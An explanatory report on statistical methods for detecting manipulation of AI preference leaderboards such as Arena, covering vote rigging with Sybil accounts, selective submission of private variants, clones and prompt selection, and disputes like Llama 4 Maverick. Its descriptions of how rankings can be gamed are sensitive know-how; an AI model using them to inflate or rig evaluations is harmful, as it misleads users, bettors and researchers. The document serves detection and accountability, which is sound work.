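# Statistical Forensics for Detecting Manipulation in AI Leaderboards and Preference Arenas

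## How preference arenas rank models and how a ranking can be gamed

A preference arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. The operator turns the votes into a ranking. The largest, Arena, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. AI companies cite its rankings, and traders bet on them.

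Statistical forensics searches data for patterns that honest behaviour would rarely produce. Investigators have used it on research papers with impossible averages, election returns and networks of fake accounts. Arena rankings also seem suited to these methods because they rest on millions of votes from strangers. To test for tampering, investigators first need to know what untampered votes look like and how votes become scores.

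### From a vote to a score

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, the core of which has changed little since. Each comparison, called a battle, starts when a visitor types any prompt. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor can pick a winner, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until the difference is clear. The site reveals the names only after the vote.

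According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if they are cast before the models' names are revealed. Votes from a separate mode that lets visitors choose two models by name do not count. People may vote as often as they like, and the site draws a new pair of models after each vote. The 2024 version also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker, because a chatbot that identifies itself is no longer anonymous.

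Arena publishes the rules for drawing models in its leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least a fifth of battles involve only public models. The remaining places may go to private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model under code names. Public models typically have equal chances of selection, with adjustments. An earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), listed extra battles for new and leading models as an example.

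To get from battles to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength, written ξ, and derives every win probability from the difference between two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

Arena's software computes the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It weights each vote by the inverse of that pair's chance of selection, so a pair that meets often does not dominate the result. Because the software fits all the votes together, a vote between two models can shift the scores of others. The site at first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts only the two players' ratings after each game.

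Only differences between strengths matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Arena scores are the same strengths on a chess-like scale: multiply ξ by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and add a constant. In those units the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

If one model is rated 1500 and another 1400, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.562. The stronger model's expected win rate is therefore 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% win rate. A 10-point lead gives a 51.4% win rate, which a visitor could not distinguish from an even chance.

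The formula makes the strong assumption that a single number can describe each model's strength. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, regardless of how often voters choose A when they compare the two directly.

### How sure a score is

Scores come with a margin of error because another sample of visitors would have voted a little differently. For two models that meet in *n* battles, with a win probability *p*, the 95% margin on the gap between their scores is roughly 1.96 × 173.7 / √(*np*(1 − *p*)). With the 64% win rate from the example:

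| Battles | Margin on the win rate (percentage points) | Margin on the 100-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.4 | ±71 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±22 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | ±7 |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 | ±2 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and typically collects more. Its actual margins depend on the whole network of battles. Chiang and colleagues computed them with a method that stays valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula does not fit the votes exactly.

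A 2025 case shows how noisy the scores can be. Critics had entered the same model checkpoint (one saved copy of a model's weights) twice and got different scores. Arena replied that the scores were 1069 (±27) and 1054 (about ±20), so their intervals overlapped.

Since November 2025, Arena has shown two kinds of rank. The raw rank orders models by score, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places that the margins allow. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst place is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Suppose a model scores 1500 ± 5 and its nearest rivals score 1504 ± 5 and 1490 ± 4. It has a raw rank of 2 and a rank spread of 1 to 2, because the leader's interval overlaps its own and the third model's does not.

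These margins account only for random sampling error. False votes narrow the interval just as honest votes do, but they center it on the wrong score.

### What a high rank is worth

Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024. On 29 June 2026, Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes, over 10 million monthly users and annualized revenue of $100 million. Arena earns that revenue by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and AI labs, so it ranks some of its own customers. In October, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported that Arena had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

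Prediction markets add a more direct motive to game the rankings. On these exchanges, people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and several contracts settle on Arena's leaderboard. Under the terms of Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, each contract pays $1 if a named model ranks first at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on a given date. The terms were written when statistically close models could share a rank, and they break ties by Arena score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release. Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays out if a given company holds first place alone at any one daily check before the deadline.

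Under both sets of terms, revisions to the leaderboard after the contract expires don't count. Kalshi can review an outcome before it pays, but if Arena found and deleted false votes a week later, the winning bettor would normally keep the money. Investigators have far less time to notice manipulation by a bettor, who needs the ranking to be wrong for one morning, than by a lab that wants a reputation and needs it to be wrong for months.

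Accrue listed a total trading volume of $29.0 million for Polymarket's contracts on which company would have the best model at the end of January 2026. Of that, $7.5 million concerned Meituan, a Chinese delivery company whose chances ended at zero, so the total overstates the money at stake on a close race. Some exchanges restrict insiders. The rules shown on Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* bar trading by employees of the ranking's operator and by anyone who holds important non-public information. That ban would presumably cover a lab employee who had seen the private test scores of an unreleased model.

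### Four ways to game a ranking

**Vote rigging** means voting for or against a chosen model regardless of which answer is better. Anyone can try it, including fans, bettors, and employees of the model's lab or a rival lab. Because battles are anonymous, the voter has to recognise the target from its answer. The voter also has to wait for the target to appear, and if 200 models have equal chances, each appears in only 1% of battles. Sybil accounts (many accounts under one person's control) spread the votes so that no single account casts many. A lab that runs its model on its own servers has an advantage over outsiders because it receives the prompt, so a colluding employee can confirm which answer is the lab's. Researchers have simulated such attacks to find how many votes it takes to change a model's rank.

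In **selective submission**, a lab enters several private variants, looks at the scores and publishes only the best, so every vote can be honest. This practice was at issue in the 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4 models. Only a model's provider can do this, and Arena's policy permits it. Providers may enter multiple variants, and Arena reports the results to them privately and lists a model only once it is public. Part of the benefit is legitimate, because the best-scoring variant may really be the best, but the rest is luck. A lab that published only the higher score of the twin checkpoints would have gained 15 points over its other result without improving anything.

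As a remedy, Arena marks a score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The earlier selection doesn't affect these votes, so they should lower a score that was high by luck. How much they lower it depends on how many votes Arena collects and whether it keeps the old ones in the calculation, and the policy specifies neither.

**Clones** are identical or nearly identical copies of a model that a provider enters as separate competitors. They give the provider extra draws in the lottery just described, and they can also shift the ranking by changing which models meet. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time, their Bradley-Terry scores are equal. If an exact copy of B is added and all four models meet equally often, A gains a second opponent that it usually beats, and C gains a second opponent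 that it usually loses to. Refitting the formula then puts A about 35 points above B and C about 35 below, even though the models' answers and the voters are the same. Real preferences are rarely this circular, so the usual effect should be smaller, but a provider that owned both A and B would have a reason to enter the copy.

The last method is **choosing prompts that suit one model** and then voting honestly on the answers. It works because models' relative strengths vary by subject. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an older open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations, which correspond to gaps of about 585 and 23 points on the Arena scale. Thirty prompts per topic give only rough figures, but the difference is very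 large. Voters who asked only for Python games could therefore widen GPT-4's lead.

Fans and bettors can choose prompts with a result in mind as easily as labs can, and they don't need to identify the models during the battle. In 2025 LMArena, as the company then called itself, pointed out that around 70% of each month's prompts were new, so no model could prepare for them. This is a good answer to worries about memorised questions, but it doesn't address voters who choose their questions to favour a model.

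### What a forensic test has to do

A forensic test begins with a null model, a description of what the data would look like without manipulation. The analyst then chooses a statistic that measures how far the real data depart from that model, and decides how large a departure to treat as suspicious. That threshold sets the false-positive rate, the share of unmanipulated cases that the test will flag.

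For the twin checkpoints, the null model is that both have the same true strength, and the departure from it is the 15-point gap between their scores. Dividing the two margins by 1.96 gives standard errors of about 14 and 10 points, which combine to about 17, so the gap is less than one standard error. If the two sampling errors are independent, identical models would differ by at least 15 points about 38% of the time. Arena was right that the gap is unremarkable, although it checked whether the intervals overlap, which is a cruder method because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the gap is too large to put down to chance. A 15-point gain from selecting a lucky score would look just as unremarkable, so a forensic analyst could not detect it by the size of the gap alone.

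Chiang and colleagues built a test of this kind for individual voters. Their null model was that a user's votes on a pair of models resemble everyone else's earlier votes on that pair. For each vote, they computed a p-value, the probability under the null model of a result at least as extreme, and they combined these into a running total for each user. They tried the test on 25 anomalous users, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" repeated a hundred times, and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 users, 13 of whom were anomalous.

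The paper gives a true positive rate of 90%, which seems to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 out of 14. By the usual definition, the rate is the share of anomalous users whom the test caught, 13 out of 25, or 52%. The false-positive rate was 1 in 25, or 4%. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common anomalous users are, and in this trial they were half the users by design. Suppose they were only 1%. Among 10,000 users, the test would catch 52 of the 100 anomalous ones and flag 396 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. A sample of 25 honest users is also far too small to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

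Testing more models produces more false positives. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 20 of 400 honestly ranked models.

A departure too large for chance may still have an innocent cause. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of battles as experts. The students checked the answers' facts and agreed with the crowd's votes only 73% to 83% of the time. A careful voter who catches errors that others miss will therefore look unusual in a test that treats the crowd as normal. A burst of votes can follow a new model's launch, as it did in the site's early data. A new model's surprisingly high score may also come from the ranking method. Michigan Engineering (2025) reported research in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and could otherwise make a newer model look stronger than it was. Arena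 has since added a reweighting feature for models with fewer battles.

### Three levels of data

The tests an investigator can run depend on the data Arena lets them see. Arena's public leaderboard shows each model's rank, rank spread, score, margin of error and number of votes. An outsider can check whether these figures are consistent with one another, but the leaderboard doesn't show who voted, which prompts they voted on, or the scores of private variants that a provider withdrew.

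The next level is released votes without user identities. LMArena published its ranking software, Arena-Rank, with instructions for running it on a public set of about 140,000 votes from July 2025. Each record names the two models and the winner. Other releases include the prompt text. An analyst can check these records for lopsided results between particular pairs of models or, where prompts are included, for unusually many similar prompts.

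This openness lets anyone audit Arena's method, but nobody can recompute today's scores, because that dataset amounts to less than 0.2% of the votes Arena had counted by June 2026. Arena's policy therefore goes too far in stating that anyone can audit the leaderboard. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) argued for releasing all of the data because some providers had collected far more of it than others. Arena cites privacy and methodological reasons for withholding full conversation logs.

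The third level is the platform's own logs. Chiang and colleagues used IP addresses to group votes by user. Without some such identifier, an outsider cannot tell whether a thousand votes came from one person or a thousand, so Arena is almost the only party that can search for Sybil accounts. Arena also holds the results of the private variants, which are the direct evidence of selective submission. In 2026 Arena opened a programme that offers outside researchers up to $50,000 per project and, for selected projects, possible access to its datasets under agreement.

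## Public disputes over arena rankings

Complaints about arena rankings often start when someone uses a highly ranked model and finds it worse than they expected from its score. One such complaint is weak evidence, because one person's questions differ from those that arena voters ask. In April 2025, complaints like this led to the best-documented dispute over an arena ranking, which was not about false votes.

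### Llama 4 Maverick

On the first weekend of that month, Meta released two models, Scout and the larger Maverick. The company claimed that Maverick could beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many common benchmarks, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). In its announcement, Meta also cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, enough for second place, and attributed it to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick.

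People who tried Maverick elsewhere soon noticed that it behaved differently from the model in the arena. The differences remained even when testers used the standing instructions that Meta recommended, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Nathan Lambert's newsletter article *Llama 4*, published in Interconnects, explained the differences by citing Meta's own statement that the arena had ranked a different model. Lambert called the results "fake", which goes too far, since a real model had earned the score. His stronger complaint was that Meta had not released that model, so nobody who downloaded Maverick could get the performance that Meta advertised.

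Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. It also promised to update its rules. Meta acknowledged the customisation within days. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and called the entry a chat-optimized version that "also performs well on LMArena".

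It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta entered the model under an accurate name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but did not warn that the score did not apply to the version people could download. LMArena's complaint about Meta's "interpretation" did not allege a violation.

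LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, both answers and the votes. The Decoder reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. If LMArena chose the battles fairly, 2,000 are enough to estimate a win rate to within about two percentage points, so outsiders could check that the votes supported a high score and read the answers people had voted for. The reviewer in Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters consistently chose long answers that were often wrong.

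Surge AI has made a broader version of that complaint. Its staff checked 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, whereas the graduate students recruited by Chiang and colleagues disagreed with the crowd only 17% to 27% of the time. With 500 votes, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance does not explain the difference. The staff and the students must have judged different kinds of votes or applied different standards. Surge AI sells human evaluation of models, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that volunteers judge badly. Even if it is right, voters who are fooled by a confident wrong answer are still voting honestly, so their votes are not evidence of manipulation.

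The strongest evidence came when LMArena tested the released version of Maverick. The Decoder reported that it was in 32nd place on 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* noted that it ranked behind older competitors, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The thirty-place difference may be smaller than it sounds, because models in the middle of the table often differ by only a few points.

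LMArena already had an option, "style control", that partly corrects for this sort of tuning by adjusting scores for features such as answer length and formatting. When The Decoder switched it on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. If length and formatting had been its only advantages, a good adjustment should have moved it much closer to the released version's position. Either the adjustment misses much of what voters liked, perhaps the tone, or the two versions differed in more than style.

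Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said users were seeing uneven quality because the services hosting the new models needed several days to get their software working properly. This may account for some early complaints, but it does little to explain the gap between the two arena entries, since Meta had already said that one was a customised version. Al-Dahle also denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test questions. The arena results neither support nor refute that accusation.

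In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". By LeCun's account, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was not a neutral source. He was leaving Meta to start a company, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported, and was openly critical of its AI operation. In the quoted remarks, he discussed benchmarks in general and did not mention the arena, but he described the same practice that Meta had acknowledged there and said its purpose was to get better results.

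The episode also drew attention to LMArena's private testing. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, discussed an audit in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that counted 27 private variants Meta had tested before the launch. LMArena responded to the audit, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." That had not been true of Maverick a few weeks earlier, although LMArena had since changed its rules. The response also does not address labs that test many variants and then release the one with the best score. Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and the scores of those it did not release.

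A test of the votes alone would not have caught the switch, because the votes were real and the score was accurate for the model that received them. An investigator would have needed to compare the arena model's answers with the released model's answers to the same prompts. Users did this informally and learned from the label in Meta's announcement why the answers differed.

### A confession that nobody could check

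Another 2025 dispute did involve alleged false votes. A Reddit user claimed to have rigged votes on Chatbot Arena with a script and made money by betting on the ranking. The post is gone, but some of the comments survive. One commenter gave the profit as $10,000, and another as $15,000 from two markets. The poster had also written, "If I'm doing it, then someone else is also doing it", and suggested that Google was a likely culprit. An account in the name of Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied that the company was not doing this.

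LMArena disputed the claim. In the parts of its reply that commenters quoted, it said a Python script would not be enough to get past its defences and that an attacker "may not notice" when the site filtered out their votes. It also said it would release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. One commenter wrote that the moderators had removed the post at LMArena's request, and objected that readers could no longer read the original account.

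Another commenter pointed out that LMArena had not said it found or blocked the poster's votes, although the poster had described the attack in enough detail for the company to find it in its logs. LMArena had said only that its defences would stop such an attack. Even if a new attack failed in the promised test, the earlier votes might still have counted, because the test would show only that the defences worked that day.

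The poster could not have been sure either. Silent filtering is a sensible defence, because an attacker who gets no error message does not learn what to change. But it also means that users see the same page whether the site counts their votes or discards them. The poster could know that the script had pressed the buttons and that the bets had paid off, but not whether the script had caused the bets to pay off.

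How much the winning bets prove depends on the odds. Mousterou (2025) listed the 3 January 2025 prices for a Polymarket contract on which model would lead Chatbot Arena at the end of that month, with Gemini at 83% and ChatGPT at 13%. If those prices were accurate, a person who backed two independent 83% favourites would win both bets 69% of the time without rigging anything. Winning two independent bets on 13% outsiders would be much more suspicious, because it would happen less than 2% of the time. The size of the profit does not show which kind of bet the poster made. At those prices, a $10,000 profit required a stake of about $49,000 on the favourite or about $1,500 on the outsider. The poster's trading history would show which it was, but not whether the votes had moved the ranking.

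An outsider would therefore need LMArena's private logs to settle the question, including each vote's time and source and whether the site discarded it. LMArena could have settled it by publishing the number of matching votes and what happened to them. Neither side's account is implausible, and the public evidence does not favour either.

In a January 2025 note printed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), LMArena's team said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the existing leaderboard. The researchers behind that paper had warned the site in August 2024 that it might be open to attack, and had helped it strengthen its defences. By the time of the note, the site used bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. Those measures give the statement some weight, but the team would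 not know about any manipulation that its detectors missed. The test that Chiang and colleagues tried in 2024 had missed about half of the anomalous users, even though those users were not necessarily trying to hide.

### When a platform publishes what it found

Spotify's response to fraudulent streams shows what a fuller answer might look like. In June 2026, the song "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd rose to first place on Spotify's daily US chart. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi had put the chance of Todd reaching number one before the end of the month at roughly 2.5%. Caleb Davies, a frequent bettor, drew public attention to the suspicious streams, according to The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026). Spotify then removed 500,000 fraudulent streams and moved the song down to fourth.

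Kalshi had already paid out on the original chart. In *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, Castle estimates that buyers of the contract could have made around 20 times their stake. Castle, which sells protection against bots, also notes that no public evidence links the streams to the bets. The timing is suspicious, but The Fader's headline goes further than the evidence. Todd and the record label appear not to have been involved.

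Spotify's correction showed that the streams were false, how many there were and how far they had moved the song. Outsiders still have to trust Spotify's classification, because they cannot inspect the streams, but they learned much more from the correction than from LMArena's reply to the Reddit poster. Only the culprit's identity and motive remained unknown. Arena could soon face a similar test, because a Polymarket contract that Castle found will settle based on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 December.

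### A voice model that won 91 of 92 battles

Some accusations rest only on personal experience. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked at Tesla and OpenAI, became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model held first place by a wide margin but performed worse in Karpathy's own use, The Decoder reported. Willison had the opposite complaint about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a favourite for daily work that ranked 20th at the end of April 2025. Neither offered evidence of manipulation, and their experiences may differ from the rankings because they do different work from the typical Arena visitor.

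Karpathy suggested also looking at OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models and ranks them by usage. Customers pay for the models they choose, so their choices should reflect usefulness and cost. Willison saw a weakness in this ranking too, because a single large customer could shift it by changing models.

In July 2026 the same kind of complaint led to an investigation at a much smaller arena. The Riyadh company Navid runs the Arabic TTS Arena, where people compare computer-generated Arabic speech (Middle East AI News, *Saudi AI firm launches community-driven Arabic TTS leaderboard*). Users reported that some voices' high rankings did not match what they heard. The arena's reviewers found that on 23 July the model Audar-TTS-V1-Pro had won 91 of its 92 battles. According to Rashad's *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard*, a proposed rule for filtering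 votes would have dropped it from second place to fifteenth.

Luck is unlikely to explain Audar's record that day. Even if Audar had a 90% chance of winning each battle, which would be extraordinary for a model that was not in first place, it would win at least 91 out of 92 only about once in 1,400 attempts. The chance rises to 5% only if the model's true win rate is about 95%, equivalent to a lead of more than 500 points on the Arena scale. These figures assume that the battles were independent. A lopsided result is much less surprising if a few people with similar tastes cast most of the votes.

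The reviewers looked at the prompts and concluded that the votes were legitimate and that the surge reflected Audar's strength in Saudi and Gulf Arabic. They used a classifier to sort all the prompts by dialect and found large differences across dialects. AIC TTS led in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the votes. Different models led in the Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Maghrebi dialects.

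The arena deleted none of its 6,622 votes. It added separate rankings for each dialect and more test sentences from underrepresented regions. These changes were reasonable, since the single ranking had mostly measured formal Arabic. The case for the 92 battles themselves is weaker. Rashad acknowledges that Audar's result in Gulf Arabic is uncertain without the day of the surge, because the remaining data are limited, so the best evidence that Audar excels at Gulf Arabic comes largely from the votes under suspicion. A group of Gulf speakers who wanted Audar to win could have produced a similar pattern, whether or not they listened carefully.

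The reviewers may still be right. Their explanation fits the prompts, and deleting honest votes would have penalised a model for being good at a less common dialect. Outsiders can check the decision because the arena makes its votes auditable and its rules open source. More Gulf votes from other days would be the most useful evidence. If Audar keeps winning nearly every battle, the innocent explanation becomes much stronger.

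### What brought each dispute to light

| Dispute | First public clue | What investigators or the parties established |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Users' comparisons and the label in Meta's announcement | The ranked model was a customised version that Meta had not released |
| Reddit vote-rigging claim | The poster's confession | Nothing beyond the claim and the denial |
| Gemini's first place | Karpathy's own use of the model | Nothing about manipulation |
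| Arabic TTS Arena | Users' complaints, then a count of one day's battles | The surge was real, and the operator judged it legitimate |
| "Earrings" on Spotify | A bettor's report of suspicious streams | Spotify removed 500,000 false streams, but no public evidence identifies who was responsible |

No leak exposed any of the arena cases. LeCun's interview is the closest to one, but it appeared nine months after Meta had acknowledged using a different version. Meta's label did far more to expose the discrepancy, and Meta could have left it out. If Meta had listed the experimental model simply as "Maverick", users would still have noticed a difference, but Al-Dahle's explanation about faulty hosting would have been much harder to rule out.

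In the only arena dispute where a statistical anomaly was central, the operator kept every vote. Reviewers used the anomaly to identify which day to examine, but they needed the prompts to interpret it. In the Spotify case, part of the warning came from the betting market. Outsiders can watch prediction market prices even when they cannot see a platform's logs, so an unexplained rise in the price of an unlikely winner just before a ranking changes could be worth investigating. It would not prove rigging, because a trader with inside knowledge of a coming model would also buy early.

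None of the arena disputes produced a confirmed case of vote rigging, so researchers have no real examples on which to measure how often a detection test succeeds. The lack of confirmed cases is also poor evidence of how common rigging is, since a careful attacker has no reason to confess and the people best placed to find one work for the platform.

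## An outside audit of Chatbot Arena

In most of the arena disputes, the operator held the evidence that could have settled the matter. In early 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues, a team of 13 outside researchers, collected some of that evidence themselves. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, their audit of Chatbot Arena published that April, examined whether the site treated all model makers alike and concluded that its practices gave a few large companies an advantage. It did not look for false votes. Arena, then called LMArena, replied with a list of six claims that it considered incorrect.

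### A competitor's audit

Several of the audit's authors work at Cohere, a company whose models compete in the arena. They recommended more battles for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Cohere makes some of those. They had also entered the twin checkpoints.

Cohere's place in the arena gave the team data that an ordinary outsider could not get:

| Data | Amount | Period | Where it came from |
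|---|---|---|---|
| Battle records | About 1.8 million battles | April 2023 to January 2025 | Public releases, plus 43,729 battles that LMArena shared with Cohere |
| Leaderboard snapshots | 14,300 entries | January 2024 to April 2025 | Public releases |
| Prompts | 197,217 single-question conversations | November 2024 to April 2025 | Arena traffic to Cohere's own models |
| Scraped battles | 5,864 battles | January to March 2025 | A script that visited the site |

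The combined data covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. They did not include LMArena's logs, and most of the public battle records lacked prompts, so the team left the study of vote rigging to other researchers.

Arena had interests of its own. The research group that started the site wrote in its policy (LMSYS, 2024) that it relied entirely on gifts of money, cloud computing or API credits (prepaid use of a company's models), given with "no strings attached". The companies that make the models are best placed to give API credits. Arena now also sells evaluations to AI labs and needs them to keep supplying new models. Both sides therefore had something to gain from the argument, but many of their figures can be checked against each other.

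### Asking anonymous models who made them

The team found that LMArena removed private variants from the data it released, so they looked for them on the live site. Their script opened about 150 battles a day and asked both models, "Who are you?", sometimes adding a request to name whoever trained them. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the rankings. As a further precaution, the script asked an easy follow-up question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

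The team used this method to identify 64 private models from ten providers, and found another 14 whose makers they could not determine. They attributed 27 to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none. In a separate scrape of about 500 battles on the leaderboard for questions about images, the team found 16 more from Meta, bringing its total to 43.

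The scrape was large enough to find most variants that received much traffic. At 150 battles a day for a week, it would almost certainly have recorded a variant that appeared in 1% of battles, but it had about a one-in-three chance of missing a variant that appeared in 0.1%.

Singh and colleagues wrote that Meta tested all 27 models in March alone, just before it released Llama 4. But their own sampling records include February battles with two of them, code-named frost and anonymous-engine-2. Testing evidently began before March, though both models may still have been running then.

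Attribution is the weaker step because a model's statements about its origin only reflect its training or instructions and may be wrong. The team acknowledged this and published the code names, the number of identifying answers from each model, and example responses. Readers can use these records to see where the method is strong or weak.

The evidence is good for most of the Meta variants. Answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta" identified kronus 73 times and polus 57 times. The example answers from 18 of the 27 variants named Meta as the maker. Those from the other nine gave only the name Llama and what it stands for, "Large Language Model Meta AI". Llama is an open-weight model, so another company could have adapted it and left that answer unchanged. Nvidia had two adapted Llama models in the arena at the time, although their answers named Nvidia.

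Seven of the nine doubtful variants shared the name "unicorn-engine" and gave only 18 identifying answers between them, with two giving just one each. Even if they were Meta's, they may have received too few votes for their scores to help much in choosing a model.

The method also misidentified the maker of six models with names such as "p2l-router-7b", whose responses named OpenAI or Google. The team assigned them to LMArena instead, because the names matched an LMArena research project on routers, which pass each prompt to another model. The responses presumably came from whichever model the router had chosen. Less obvious names could have misled the team.

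The auditors could have estimated the error rate by asking the same question of public models, whose makers they knew, but they report no such test. In a small check on Cohere's own private variants, all six correctly named Cohere.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. Some of the 14 unidentified models may have belonged to Meta or Google, and a provider can instruct a model not to disclose who made it. Amazon's "raspberry" usually didn't disclose this, naming Amazon only three times.

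The best outside support for the count of 27 is that LMArena did not dispute it. The company knew the true number and disputed six other claims, and it could easily have challenged a large overcount. Eighteen is therefore a cautious minimum for Meta on the main leaderboard, and 27 is probably close to the truth.

### Whether the testing was secret

Singh and colleagues called the private testing "undisclosed" and argued that only preferred providers knew about it. Arena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for.

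The policy supports much of that answer. In the version dated 31 May 2024, LMSYS said that a provider could test an unreleased model under an anonymous label, receive the result privately and withdraw the model. Readers could have inferred that poor results might never become public. But the policy described the process for one model at a time and did not mention testing many variants at once. Arena effectively conceded this omission by promising that a future version would "explicitly state" that providers could do this. Willison, who had known about the previews, was surprised by their scale.

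In the same 2024 policy, LMSYS promised that its data releases would include models that had never been on the leaderboard, labeled "anonymous". LMArena apparently did not keep that promise. According to the audit, the released data omitted all battles involving those models. With those battles included, outsiders could have seen how much private testing was going on without needing a script, though not which company was doing it.

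The evidence of favouritism is weaker. The team inferred from the uneven numbers of variants that LMArena had told only some providers they could test several. The numbers could also differ because large companies build more models, as Arena pointed out, and an academic lab with one model to release has little use for 27 variants. The audit contains no case of a provider who asked to test several variants and was refused.

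Arena also noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs "like xAI/OpenAI". That comparison is selective because it omits Google and Meta, to which the audit attributed ten and 43 private models respectively. It does suggest that the scrape missed little of OpenAI's testing, since the three OpenAI variants that the team found are a third of Cohere's nine.

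The team also pointed to how quickly the top-ranked model changed. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another Gemini version took it back the next day. They thought this sequence unlikely unless Google had been testing several variants at once. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a company that saves new versions of a model every week could release two versions a week apart without having tested them side by side.

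The two sides also disagree widely about how much a provider gains by publishing only its best score. Private variants gave providers valuable prompts as well.

### Who received the prompts

A company that hosts its own model receives the prompts, but it gets the votes and the rivals' answers only if LMArena shares them. Providers whose models run on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask LMArena for data from 20% of the battles involving their models.

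Singh and colleagues estimated from the leaderboard's battle counts that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8%, about 68 times the combined share of the main academic and non-profit labs. The leaderboard counts exclude private variants, so the estimates are probably too low for the companies that tested the most of them.

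These shares alone do not show that LMArena favoured anyone. Of the 66 public models that the script encountered in early 2025, 15 (23%) were Google's and nine (14%) were OpenAI's. The data shares and model counts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Google's share of the data was due in large part to the number of models it had entered.

How often models are drawn for battles is better evidence of unequal treatment. If every model had an equal chance of being drawn, each would appear in only a percent or two of battles. For each provider, the team calculated the highest share of battles that any one of its models reached in a single day, which was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

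Using the maximum exaggerates such differences, because the script collected only 100 to 200 battles on a typical day and a provider with many models gets many chances at an unusually high count. If each of a provider's models truly appeared in 10% of battles, the highest of 40 daily rates, each based on 150 battles, would average about 15%. This is a mild form of the error criticized in the audit, taking the best of several noisy measurements. The effect is much too small to explain the difference between 3.3% and 34%.

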